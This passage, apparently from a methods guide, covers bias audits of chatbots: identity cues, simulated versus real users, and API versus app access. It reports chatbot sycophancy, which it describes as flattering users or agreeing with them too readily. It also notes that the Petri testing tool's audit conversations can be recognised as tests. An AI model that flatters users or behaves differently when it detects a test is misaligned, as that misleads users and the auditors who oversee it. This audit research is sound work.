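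Names also suggest age, class, religion and region. Tonneau and colleagues used names from three published sources. For Black women, one list has Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which sound like an older generation, while another has Jamiya and Laniya, which sound much younger. One list of White men's names includes Binyomin and Yitzchok, which suggest an Orthodox Jewish family, and Kacper and Patryk, which are Polish. An auditor who takes five names from such a list could easily end up comparing age groups or religions.

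The effect of a name can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Eloundou and colleagues describe a user who asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT took to mean either education or engineering. How often it chose each meaning varied with the user's name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", this difference disappeared. Other effects are easier to anticipate, such as ChatGPT recommending Asian restaurants to users with Asian-sounding names.

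Men and women may ask about different things and in different styles. A test that sends the same message under two names also cannot detect how those differences affect the system's responses.

### Dialect

Everyone writes in some dialect, so this cue is present in every prompt. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke tested it on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. They started with Amazon's published example questions, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean, and rewrote them in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English using Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammar rules documented by linguists. They then made some versions less formal by removing capitals and punctuation and adding typos, and entered all 720 prompts by hand in the Amazon app. Rufus gave the same answer whenever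 they repeated a prompt, so they ran each one only once.

Rufus made significantly more errors when the prompt was in African American, Indian or Singaporean English than when it was in standard American English. A missing "is" caused many of the errors. Speakers of African American and Singaporean English can leave the verb out, which turns "Is this jacket machine washable?" into "This jacket machine washable?" Rufus failed on 25 of 36 such prompts (69%), because it searched for other products instead of answering. It failed on 6 of 108 prompts (6%) that included the verb. The 36 prompts include the same sentences with and without capitals, punctuation and typos, so they amount to fewer than 36 separate tests, but a gap this wide is still unlikely to be due to chance.

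Without its verb, the question looks like a search query, so anyone who types in shorthand might run into the same problem. The auditors were careful not to claim bias against Black Americans or Singaporeans. Software wrote the prompts, not people using their own dialects, so the results show only bias against text in those dialects.

The software also changes prompts more for some dialects than for others. Multi-VALUE has 32 features for Chicano English and 76 for Appalachian English. Many Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals, while some Appalachian English ones changed so much that the researchers had to generate them again. The lack of a significant effect for Chicano English may therefore mean only that the prompts given to Rufus contained little of the dialect.

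Existing texts cause other problems. Some earlier audits used a dataset that pairs tweets in African American English with standard English versions written by crowdworkers. The workers had instructions to correct punctuation, spell out abbreviations and delete emoticons. Many also dropped swear words, although they were supposed to keep most of them. A model that reacts badly to the original tweets may therefore be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

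Harvey and colleagues also advise against rewriting prompts with a language model, because these models exaggerate dialect. Tonneau and colleagues did use one, GPT-5 nano, which turned "I have had unexplained weight loss" into "I done had unexplained weight loss". A native speaker checked all 546 phrases used to build the prompts and corrected only two, which is reassuring, but this is one person's judgement.

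### Saved memory

A memory entry reaches the model without the user typing anything, so it is a convenient place for a cue. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied how these entries are created, using 179,057 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in the same four countries. They compared each memory entry with the message just before it. In over 95% of cases, that message contained no request to save anything. They detected requests by searching for phrases such as "remember this" in several languages, allowing for typos, so they may have missed requests phrased differently.

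Memory also alters the information people give. Zaman and Hoque found that it often turned a passing remark about a symptom into a lasting trait. For instance, someone who complains of sleeping badly during exams might end up with a memory that says they have insomnia. In the newer version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", a background process combines information from many conversations, so a real memory is likely to mix several facts that the system selected. A line such as "User is a Black male" has the form of a memory, but ordinary use may rarely isolate one trait like this.

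### Earlier conversation

Conversation history is a very common cue about who is asking, because every message after the first comes with it. Auditors usually take a conversation by a real person whose traits they know and add their own question at the end, so the prompt also reflects that person's style and interests.

Neplenbroek and colleagues did this with more than 34,000 conversations from two datasets. They asked three open models for advice on salaries, health, law, politics and government benefits. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by up to $20,000 between individual conversations.

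The topic of the conversation explained much of this. People who had chatted about luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had mentioned a tight budget or a job search got lower ones. With the model Gemma, recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,678 if they belonged to the same demographic group and $1,681 if they did not. When the topic was the same, the figures were $1,494 and $1,508. Belonging to a different group added $3 in the first case and $14 in the second.

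But some groups discuss certain topics more than others. Younger people talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salary recommendations. Other links are harder to interpret. For example, people who had talked about pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

The models could rarely infer a user's traits from a conversation. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a larger model, to guess seven traits, and it did better than always guessing the most common answer only for gender and English proficiency. Models can infer more from longer histories. When Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which people described themselves and gave a model the rest of the history, it identified country and gender fairly well. But it misclassified half of the women as men and placed none of the users aged 45 or over in the right age group. If an auditor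 used such a history to simulate a retired teacher, the chatbot might respond as it would to a young man.

### Do different cues agree?

Tonneau and colleagues compared four cues: names, stated traits, dialect and earlier conversations. They took 501 questions from an existing collection and varied the symptoms, jobs, cities and phrasing to get 14,440. The questions included whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, and whether an employer or landlord was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions whose right answer should not depend on race or gender. Two small open models (LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to answer with "Yes", "No" or a number.

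The researchers also asked every question without a cue and used the answers as a baseline. If a model recommends a doctor for tremors in 60% of runs without a cue and in 70% with Black-sounding names, the deviation for that question is 10 percentage points. Each cue has its own list of deviations, one for every question. A correlation near 1 between two lists means the two cues shift answers to the same questions in the same direction. A correlation near 0 means their effects are unrelated.

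| What the researchers compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black users and White users, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same group, names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Same group, earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Same group, names and stated traits | 0.84 |
| Same group, earlier conversation and other cues | 0.7 |
| Same group, dialect and other cues | 0.49 |
| Same group, all pairs of different cues | 0.66 |

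The cue the researchers used to signal race affected the answers more than the race itself did. Answers for two racial groups under the same cue were far more alike than answers for one group under different cues.

Part of this contrast comes from the method. The prompts for "Tyrone" and for a White-sounding name share a line about a saved memory, which may change answers regardless of the name. All deviations also share one baseline of only three runs per question, or one for GPT-5.2. An unusual baseline answer shifts the deviations for every cue together, even cues that have no effect. This raises the correlations, especially for names and conversations, where averaging over about 100 versions for each race removes most other noise. Dialect had just one version per question, so random variation may have lowered its correlations. But noise cannot easily explain why names and earlier conversations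 correlate at only about 0.7, because the researchers averaged both over many versions.

In a separate check that supports the main finding, Tonneau and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 a sample of the prompts five times each. The average recommended salary ranged from $81,700 to $93,600 across the cues and the baseline, while the standard deviation of each condition's average across repeats was at most $676. By comparison, the gap between Black and White users in GPT-5.2's salary advice was below 2% under every cue.

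The cues also led to different conclusions about bias. For each of the nine combinations of model and topic, the researchers divided the average result for Black users by that for White users. In eight of the nine, at least two cues showed gaps in opposite directions that exceeded their margins of error, and the same was true of gender. An audit that uses one cue can therefore find a gap in favour of either group, or no gap, depending on the cue. Such an audit would have reached a different conclusion from most cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

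Most of these gaps were small, so their direction could change more easily. In GPT-5.2's health advice, for example, the ratio ranged from 0.993 to 1.077 depending on the cue. A gap in which one group received twice as many recommendations as another would be less likely to reverse, though an audit could still get its size wrong.

### Why the cues disagree

Tonneau and colleagues identify two mechanisms. One is that models recognise the intended group better from some cues than from others. The researchers gave the models the same prompts and asked them to guess the user's race. When a prompt identified the user as Black, GPT-5.2 and LLaMA guessed correctly about 99% of the time. They guessed "Black" from dialect in only 9.7% and 14.5% of cases, and from earlier conversations in under 2%. From names, they did so in 4.7% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the model and the list.

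Bertrand and Mullainathan checked which race people associated with each name before using it in their study. An auditor who skips this step with a chatbot may report that it treats Black and White users alike when it did not associate the names with race.

Cues can also affect answers by changing the text in ways that have nothing to do with identity. Questions averaged 42 words without a cue and 182 or 288 words with an earlier conversation, depending on the dataset. Cues also made the text easier or harder to read, and the type of cue accounted for 45% of the variation in reading level. Reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic. This can happen even when a model doesn't recognize race. OLMo2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models.

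A model's guess about race predicted its answers in seven of the nine combinations, usually better than the race the researchers had meant to signal. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, a guess of "Black" was associated with an extra $1,239, compared with $238 for the intended race. This does not prove that the guess caused the higher salary, because some other feature of the text the model read could have influenced both.

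### A more moderate reading

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison and reached a milder conclusion. It tested ten simulated users, or *personas*, each defined by a single gender, age group, or race or ethnicity. It introduced each persona with six cues: a name or a stated trait, each in either the system prompt or the user's message, and an earlier conversation written by either a person or a language model. Seven models answered 1,666 questions, from health advice to IssueBench requests for political texts, and produced over 10.5 million responses.

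In the study by Weeber and colleagues, the answers under different cues correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.66 of Tonneau and colleagues, who correlated deviations from a baseline instead of the answers themselves. A software engineer gets a higher salary recommendation than a cashier under any cue, and such differences between questions raise the correlation between answers. For salary questions, the correlation was above 0.98, even though the cues could still change the comparison between groups.

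When Weeber and colleagues compared personas, the results depended heavily on the cue used to signal them. Of 24 combinations of task and trait, they found significant differences in 1 with names in the system prompt, 9 with human-written conversations, and 20 with traits stated in the user's message. Only two of the nine differences found with human-written conversations appeared in exactly the same form with any other cue.

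In judgements of personal conflicts and in political writing, conversations often raised scores for Black personas and lowered them for White personas, while stated traits had the opposite effect. Salary advice for older personas was up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. The models may have associated older age with more experience, although the questions already described the person's background.

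Weeber and colleagues consider human-written conversations the most realistic of their cues and suspect that stated traits exaggerate how much chatbots adapt to users. Their suspicion is plausible, but the conversations are a weak standard for judging it because each persona had only five and the researchers did not match topics across personas. Given what Neplenbroek and colleagues found, a difference between two personas could arise because one talked about travel and the other about work.

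The two studies are compatible. A chatbot's typical answer to a question is fairly stable across cues, so an audit of typical answers can probably use just one cue. Most audits of bias are meant to measure differences between groups, which are much smaller and depend on the cue.

### System prompt or user's message

An auditor can also put the same cue in either the system prompt or the user prompt. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, told six commercial models that the user belonged to one of 50 groups and asked them to describe all 50. For each group, they measured how much the negativity of the description varied with the user's identity. It generally varied more when the identity was in the system prompt. The difference between the two placements was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 0.335, and practically zero for GPT-4o-mini.

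However, the prompts differed in wording as well as placement. In the user's message, the cue was "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt named the user's group and also instructed the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". This extra instruction could explain much of the result. Claude described centrists as defenders of inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described them neutrally when the user's message did so. In another task, after the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro explained its ranking of organ transplant candidates in imitation dialect.

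Weeber and colleagues found the reverse, with stronger effects from cues in the user's message. They suggest this is because the user's message comes later in the conversation. The two studies used different tasks and had only one model in common, GPT-4o-mini, for which Neumann and colleagues found that placement hardly affected the descriptions. Placement may matter less for names than for stated identities. Eloundou and colleagues entered names both as a saved memory and in ChatGPT's custom instructions (a profile users can fill in), and the two sets of gender-bias scores correlated at 0.97.

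To isolate the effect of placement, an auditor has to move the same sentence and change nothing else. Even then, testing a system prompt that names the user's group mostly shows what a company deploying the model could do, because ordinary users cannot edit the company's system prompt.

### What an audit with one cue may claim

An audit that uses only names can show that a chatbot recommended different laptops to people with those names, but not that it favours an ethnic group. Indicating the group through dialect or an earlier conversation might produce the opposite result. A finding of no difference is just as limited, particularly if the auditor never checked whether the model associates the names with the group.

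One cue is enough for some purposes. A regulator who wants to know whether the names a chatbot stores affect its advice can vary just the name. Likewise, the Rufus audit can claim that leaving out "is" makes the assistant fail, whoever types the question. Problems arise when an audit draws conclusions about people from evidence about one kind of text.

### Designing an audit with several cues

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that real users supply and checking what else each cue adds to the prompt. For the laptop audit, the auditor could use three cues and pair each with a neutral version of similar length that doesn't suggest a student or a pensioner.

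| Cue (invented examples) | Student | Retired teacher | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trait | "I'm a first-year student." | "I'm a retired teacher." | "I'm looking for some advice." |
| Saved memory | "User is studying for first-year exams." | "User taught history until retiring." | "User prefers short answers." |
| Earlier conversation | Questions about a train trip to see university friends | Questions about a train trip to see former colleagues | Questions about a train trip |

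The neutral versions matter because any added text can change an answer. If the chatbot recommends a brand more often after all three memories, the memory format is a more likely explanation than the user's age. The auditor should also ask the question with no cue, often enough that a few odd answers do not distort every comparison.

Before the main test, the auditor can ask the model what it infers about each simulated user. The auditor should do this in separate conversations, so the question does not reveal the purpose of the audit. A cue the model does not recognise can stay in the prompt if real users supply it, but the report should give the recognition rate next to the result.

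Earlier conversations are harder to choose. The ones in the table share a topic, so the topic is unlikely to explain a difference in the laptop recommendations. But real students and pensioners talk about different things, and if those topics change the recommendations, the two groups do get different answers. A second set of conversations on topics typical of each group would capture this. If the recommendations differ only in the second set, the topics are probably the cause.

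Each cue also needs several versions, such as five different memories for each kind of user, so that the result doesn't depend on one odd phrase. Three cues, three kinds of user, five versions and the three original wordings make 135 prompts, or 1,350 runs at ten runs each, not counting the questions without a cue. An auditor who can't do that many runs should reduce the runs per prompt before the number of versions, since Gan and colleagues got better estimates from many templates than from one. Two runs per prompt would make the total 270.

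Finally, Tonneau and colleagues advise reporting the result for each cue, along with the range, instead of one pooled average. If memories raise a brand's share among students by 10 percentage points and conversations lower it by 10, the average change would be zero, even though both cues changed the recommendations.

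## How closely simulated users match real ones

If a stated trait, a saved memory and an earlier conversation can each lead to different laptop recommendations, an auditor needs to know which produces the ones closest to what real students and pensioners see. The most direct way to find out is to have real people ask their own chatbots. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, did this with 800 people and compared the answers with those given to three kinds of simulated user.

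### Eight hundred people, thirteen prompts

Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants logged in to their own accounts, pasted in 13 prompts and copied the answers into a survey. Nine of the prompts asked for five recommendations each, on subjects such as films, restaurants and credit cards. The other four came from published tests of knowledge and moral judgement. The researchers also sent every prompt to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API, where the model has no information about the person asking.

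The simulated users also went through the API, but with extra text before the question:

- *Random history* was one of 100 randomly chosen conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million real chats.
- *Relevant history* was one of the 100 WildChat conversations closest in meaning to the question.
- *Written profile* was a few sentences about an invented person.

To measure variety, the researchers took 100 answers at a time, each with five recommendations. They counted the different options, from a minimum of 5 if every answer lists the same five to a maximum of 500 if none repeats. They also worked out how often the five most popular options appeared on average. Their third measure was entropy, which rises as recommendations spread more evenly over more options. Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all the options, where p is an option's share of all recommendations. It is 1.61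 when every answer lists the same five and 6.21 when no option appears twice.

Real users' answers varied more than the API's on all nine questions and by all three measures. For the question "What are some companies I might like?", Tesla appeared in 93% of the API's answers but only 35% of real users' answers. Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%, respectively. An auditor with only the API results would have concluded that the chatbot recommends Tesla to almost everybody, when about two-thirds of the participants did not get that recommendation.

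Both kinds of history produced less variety than real users saw, and the written profile usually produced more. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones have since come out, and ChatGPT's memory now works differently, so the percentages themselves are out of date.

### The same variety with different answers

A simulation can match the variety of real answers and still be inaccurate. Suppose simulated users got Toyota 35% of the time and Nike 37%, while real users got Tesla and Patagonia at those rates, with all else equal. All three measures would be the same for both groups. Wang and colleagues call written profiles promising, but only if researchers can also get the distribution of answers right. Since an audit is usually about which brands appear, the auditor should compare each brand's share between simulated and real users.

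The profiles may have overshot because models infer too much from a little information. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set them tasks such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the person's apartment. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person were based on a stereotype or on nothing. The rate was lowest for the gift (27%) and highest for the apartment (59%). If models do the same with a written profile, recommendations for different profiles would differ too much, but nobody has tested this explanation on the field data.

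The memories ChatGPT stores about real users contain much more than a short profile. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found 2,050 memory entries in the ChatGPT data of 65 people, or about 32 each. As in the logs that Zaman and Hoque studied, ChatGPT had created nearly all of them (96%) without a detected request from the user. An auditor who creates a simulated user by typing "remember that I'm retired" is therefore testing an uncommon kind of memory.

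The API's answers also differ from those real users get for reasons other than what the chatbot knows about a person. One prompt asked for restaurants for dinner that night, and the answer should depend on the user's location. Participants may also have asked on different days and with different settings. In the survey, ChatGPT users were told to switch memory on and invited to fill in their custom instructions, so their chatbots may have been more personalised than usual. The app and the API can also differ for reasons unrelated to the user, which *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* examines.

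Copying errors probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues asked participants for links to some of their chats and checked 50 of them. Fifteen did not work and three led to a different question. Of the remaining 32, 27 contained a proper answer, four included earlier conversation that should not have been there, and one had the wrong content. Dropout is a bigger concern. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey did not finish it, some because they did not want to log in to a chatbot. People who worry about privacy may have less in their chatbot's memory, so the study may overstate personalisation for users in general.

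Two extra runs per participant would have helped separate these causes. Asking the same question twice in one account would have shown how much that person's answers vary between runs, and asking it once while logged out would have shown how much the account matters. Without these runs, the study shows that API answers were a poor guide to what users saw, but not how much of the difference was due to personalisation.

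Wang and colleagues also measured how unrelated history affects answers to 514 knowledge questions, comparing ten simulated users with random histories to ten plain runs. For 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one simulated user an answer that never appeared in the plain runs. Part of that 23% is chance, because another ten plain runs would also have produced some new answers.

### Letting a language model do the browsing

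On a social network, what users see depends on what they did before, so a simulated user has to act over days or weeks. Older sock puppets followed a script, but in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, GPT-4o controlled 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the November 2024 US election began.

The researchers first created 14 personas. They drew age, gender, race, education and location from US Census data, and political outlook from a classification of voters by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. For each post, GPT-4o read the persona's description and chose to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each persona had 80 accounts. Twenty displayed the persona's own details, and three other groups of 20 each differed from the persona in one detail that the platform could see or infer, which was age, gender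 or location. GPT-4o still acted as the original persona, so the researchers could change an account's apparent age from 25 to 55, for example, without changing its behaviour, which no study of real users could do.

GPT-4o may not react to posts as a real person would. The study argues that such biases "cancel out" when two conditions of the same persona are compared, but its limitations section restricts this claim to *additive* bias, which shifts both conditions by the same amount. The invented figures below show why this restriction matters.

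| Share of toxic posts in the feed (invented) | Account looks 25 | Account looks 55 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 4% | 6% | 2 points |
| Simulated users, bias adds 3 points | 7% | 9% | 2 points |
| Simulated users, bias doubles the share | 8% | 12% | 4 points |

Doubling is plausible because the feed reacts to what users do. If GPT-4o likes angry posts more often than people would, and X shows slightly more of them to accounts that look older, GPT-4o has more of them to like on those accounts. X may then show those accounts even more angry posts.

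The study's results suggest that behaviour and appearance interact. Changing the displayed age, gender or location had almost no effect on average across all personas. But for individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were statistically significant, about twice as many as chance would produce, and they went in different directions. If X's response to a displayed age depends on how the account behaves, it also depends on how well GPT-4o imitates the person. Because the researchers assigned the displayed details at random, the experiment can still show that these details changed what the simulated accounts saw, but not how much they would change what real people see.

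Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, used a simpler setting to measure how much error cancels when two countries are compared. Six language models answered 60 survey questions as residents of 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with real surveys. The six models shared 58% of the error variance. About 65% of this shared part was the same in every country, so subtracting one country from another removed only about 38% of the total variance. The average error was 19.9 percentage points for a single country and still 16.6 for the difference between two.

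Comparing countries is a harder test than comparing two conditions of one persona, because the model has to simulate different people. But the result is still a warning for any audit that compares a simulated student with a simulated pensioner. Using several models as a check would not solve the problem, since they can all give the same wrong answer.

### Conversations that are too smooth

Some audits need a simulated user who can reply to the chatbot, and language models tend to be easier to deal with in this role than real users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing the same customers in 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent, such as booking a flight. The models were more cooperative than people, gave all the information early, rarely seemed unsure, and quietly changed course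 when the agent made a mistake. On an index from 0 to 100 for resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. The human participants were also acting out a written task, so real customers may differ from the models even more.

According to Zhou and colleagues, these easy customers make the agent look more successful than it is with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that the direction of the error depends on the task. On the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Sorting tasks by their simulated results exaggerates this pattern, because a group with no successes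 cannot do worse in a new test.

Making single messages more realistic does not necessarily make the whole conversation realistic. Researchers tested this with Petri, an open-source program in which one language model tests another for bad behaviour, in this case excessive flattery. They gave the testing model a tool that wrote messages in the style of real WildChat users. Another model then compared an audit conversation with a real one and judged which was real. With the tool, the audit's opening message passed as the real one 47% of the time, up from 23% without it and close to the 50% expected from guessing. The tool did not make whole conversations look more realistic.

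This may be because the judging model's explanations still cited neat stories and suspiciously harmful subjects, although they cited unrealistic user behaviour less often (7% instead of 21%). The model also treated harmful subjects as suspicious in real conversations, so this sign is not specific to tests. A single question about laptops has neither sign, so audits of ordinary recommendations probably suffer less from this problem. But a chatbot may well recognise an audit as a test if it involves a thirty-message conversation about a mental health crisis.

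### What users leave out

A realistic prompt may also omit facts that determine whether the answer is good for the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues give the example of a healthy 27-year-old runner and a 17-year-old who recently finished treatment for anorexia. Both could ask how to get in shape for a big event. Advice to cut calories would be fine for the runner but dangerous for the teenager.

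The researchers asked professionals in health and finance to write profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. They then asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions, and had another language model rate the safety of the answers from 1 to 7. For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 5 when the rating model was not given the user's profile and about 3 when it was.

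Real users might have mentioned some of these facts themselves. To find out which, Kempermann and colleagues asked 100 people per topic to rank 14 kinds of personal information by how likely they were to include each in a prompt. The researchers then added the top one, three or five to the questions. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating given without the profile. Adding the facts that professionals considered most relevant instead made no clear difference, largely because the two rankings overlapped.

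These are the facts people said they would share, which may differ from what they type. The researchers also did not check the rating model against human experts, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But the study shows that the auditor should keep two descriptions of each simulated user, one with what the chatbot is told and another with everything needed to judge whether the answer suits that person.

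### Calibrating against real users

An auditor can measure how inaccurate simulated users are by comparing them with a smaller number of real ones. Real users also differ from each other, so the auditor first needs to know how much two sets of real users differ. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators this way, giving them the goals of real WildChat users. A language model described how each user behaved, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The study then compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group, using a score that is 0 when the two distributions are identical.

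For coding tasks, two sets of real users scored 0.028 when compared with each other, while the closest simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.246 (lower scores mean a closer match). For writing tasks, real users scored 0.020 and the same simulator scored 0.466. When Mehri and colleagues compared the raw conversations instead, every simulator looked close to real users, because the conversations shared topics and vocabulary. Simulators were relatively good at making requests and giving background, which is encouraging for audits that send only one message, but worse at matching people's style and reactions. Combining simulators with different habits brought the results closer to real users.

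For the laptop audit, the auditor could recruit 100 students and 100 retired teachers. Each would ask the question twice in their own account with their usual settings, and once while logged out. With their permission, the auditor would build a simulated version of each volunteer from their saved memories and run it on the same day. The auditor would use half of the volunteers to adjust the simulation and the other half to test it, because a simulation looks more accurate on the data used to adjust it.

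Passing such a test does not mean that simulated users can replace real ones in the next audit. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, make this argument about simulated participants in psychology and other behavioural research. They cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The models also found significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration*, which uses real data to correct the simulated result. In an audit, the calculation could be:

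corrected share = share among all simulated users + (share among volunteers − share among their simulated versions)

Suppose the brand comes first for 60% of 1,000 simulated students. It comes first for 45% of the 100 real students, but for 57% of their simulated versions. The corrected share is 60 + (45 − 57) = 48%.

The correction removes the bias if the volunteers represent the students the auditor wants to describe, but it may add little precision. If each volunteer and their simulated version get the same result in 80 of 100 cases, the standard error of the corrected share is about 4.6 points, compared with about 5.0 using the 100 volunteers alone. A thousand simulated students would therefore improve the estimate only slightly. They help more the more closely their results match those of the people they represent.

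Volunteers' answers can also help train a simulator, but most of them are better used to correct its results. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) tested different ways to divide 1,000 human survey responses between training and correction. Using 60% to 80% for correction worked best, and correction reduced the bias to below 5%. Responses used for training cannot also be used for correction.

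Donated chat logs are another source of data on real users. EU data protection law lets people request a copy of their data, and participants in the study by Dash and colleagues gave theirs to researchers. An auditor can use the real memories and conversations in such logs in place of invented ones. But the study required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. Of the 80 participants, 72.5% were men and only two were 65 or older, so these logs would be of little use for calibrating a simulated retired teacher.

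*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) points out that a skewed sample does less harm when different groups respond in the same way. An auditor cannot assume this in the laptop audit, which is meant to find out whether students and pensioners get different answers. Even simulated users built from suitable conversations can miss part of what people do. *SIM-UT* (2026) based its simulated patients on real conversations with medical chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India, and local teams checked them, but real conversations were still longer and more varied than the simulated ones.

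Calibration data also go out of date. Wang and colleagues published their participants' answers so that others could adjust their simulated users. Those answers show how far simulated users of GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash differed from real ones in 2025. An auditor who tests a newer chatbot needs new volunteers, and should repeat at least part of the comparison when the provider changes the model or its memory.

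## Sending prompts to the model or to the product

In the field study of 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users, the chatbots' answers may have differed from the API's because the chatbots had information about each user. But even a new account with an empty memory can get answers that differ from the API's. The laptop auditor therefore has to decide whether to test a model, such as GPT-5.4, or a product, such as ChatGPT.

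### What each access route includes

An auditor who sends prompts through the API selects the model and can add instructions. In the consumer app, the provider makes most of these choices.

| | Consumer app or website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider may switch versions without saying so | The auditor picks a named model |
| System prompt | The provider adds a hidden one | None, unless the auditor writes one |
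| Information about the user | Account, memory, custom instructions, earlier chats | Only what the auditor sends |
| Web search and other tools | The product decides when to use them | Off, unless the auditor turns them on |
| Randomness and reasoning effort | The provider sets them | The auditor can often adjust them |
| After the model answers | Formatting, citations and possibly filters | Mostly plain text |

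Most auditors use the API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, explain that using the API makes large experiments cheaper and easier and avoids noise from the chat interface. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In 96% of those studies, researchers tested models mainly through APIs.

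The API is the right choice for some questions, such as how a model will behave in a shopping assistant that a retailer wants to build on that API. But an auditor who uses the API to make claims about what ChatGPT recommends to the public needs evidence that the two give similar answers.

### The same prompts through both routes

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* compared the two routes for two ChatGPT systems, three Claude systems and two Gemini systems. The Stanford University team matched each system with the closest model available through the API and sent the same prompts to both between March and May 2026. The prompts came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six cover general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the team cut these from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative. The other three test for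 social stereotypes, expert knowledge and sycophancy. The team sent every question five times through each route.

They tried to keep everything except the route the same:

- *Routing.* A provider may send different accounts or requests to different versions of a model. The team gave all accounts with a provider the same subscription, sent everything from one network and rotated the repeats among three to five accounts. They found no significant effect of the account.
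- *Personalisation.* They created new accounts, switched off memory and chat history, and opened a new chat for every question.
- *Tools.* They turned off web search and other tools in ChatGPT and Claude. They could not do this in Gemini, so they began every Gemini prompt, on both routes, with "Please do not use web search."
- *Drift.* Providers can update a model at any time. The team's software waited until every app and API session was ready and then submitted the question to all of them within seconds.
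- *Formatting.* They converted the app's answers to plain text and scored both sets with the same software.

Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the app, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.6. All seven systems did worse in the app. They were also less consistent there. Two runs of the same question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% in the app.

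Individual results varied much more. On WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model fills in a blank, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT. On the test for stereotypes, GPT-5.3 Instant did 2.5 points better in ChatGPT than through the API. An auditor therefore can't correct an API result by subtracting 3.4 points.

The team also ranked the seven systems on each benchmark, once for each route, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average across the nine benchmarks was only 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 for expert knowledge, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 for MMLU, a set of exam questions on which every system scored between about 92% and 96%. Chance can reorder systems whose scores are that close, so the low average is partly due to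 near-ties. Chance could also reorder the brands in the laptop audit if a chatbot recommended four of them about equally often.

### Copying the app's settings

If the app's hidden system prompt caused these differences, an auditor could add it to each API request and study the product at API prices. The Stanford researchers tried this for five systems, using system prompts that had circulated publicly. Agreement between repeats fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was no longer significantly different from the app's 94.8%. But the mean absolute accuracy gap, which counts differences in either direction, hardly changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The individual gaps listed in the appendix have smaller averages, 3.8 points before and 4.2 after, but they show no improvement either.

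The added prompts changed accuracy, but often by too much or in the wrong direction. In the sycophancy test, the model judged each personal conflict twice, once as told by each side, and lost points if it sided with the user both times.

| Sycophancy test, higher is less sycophantic | API | API with system prompt | App |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |
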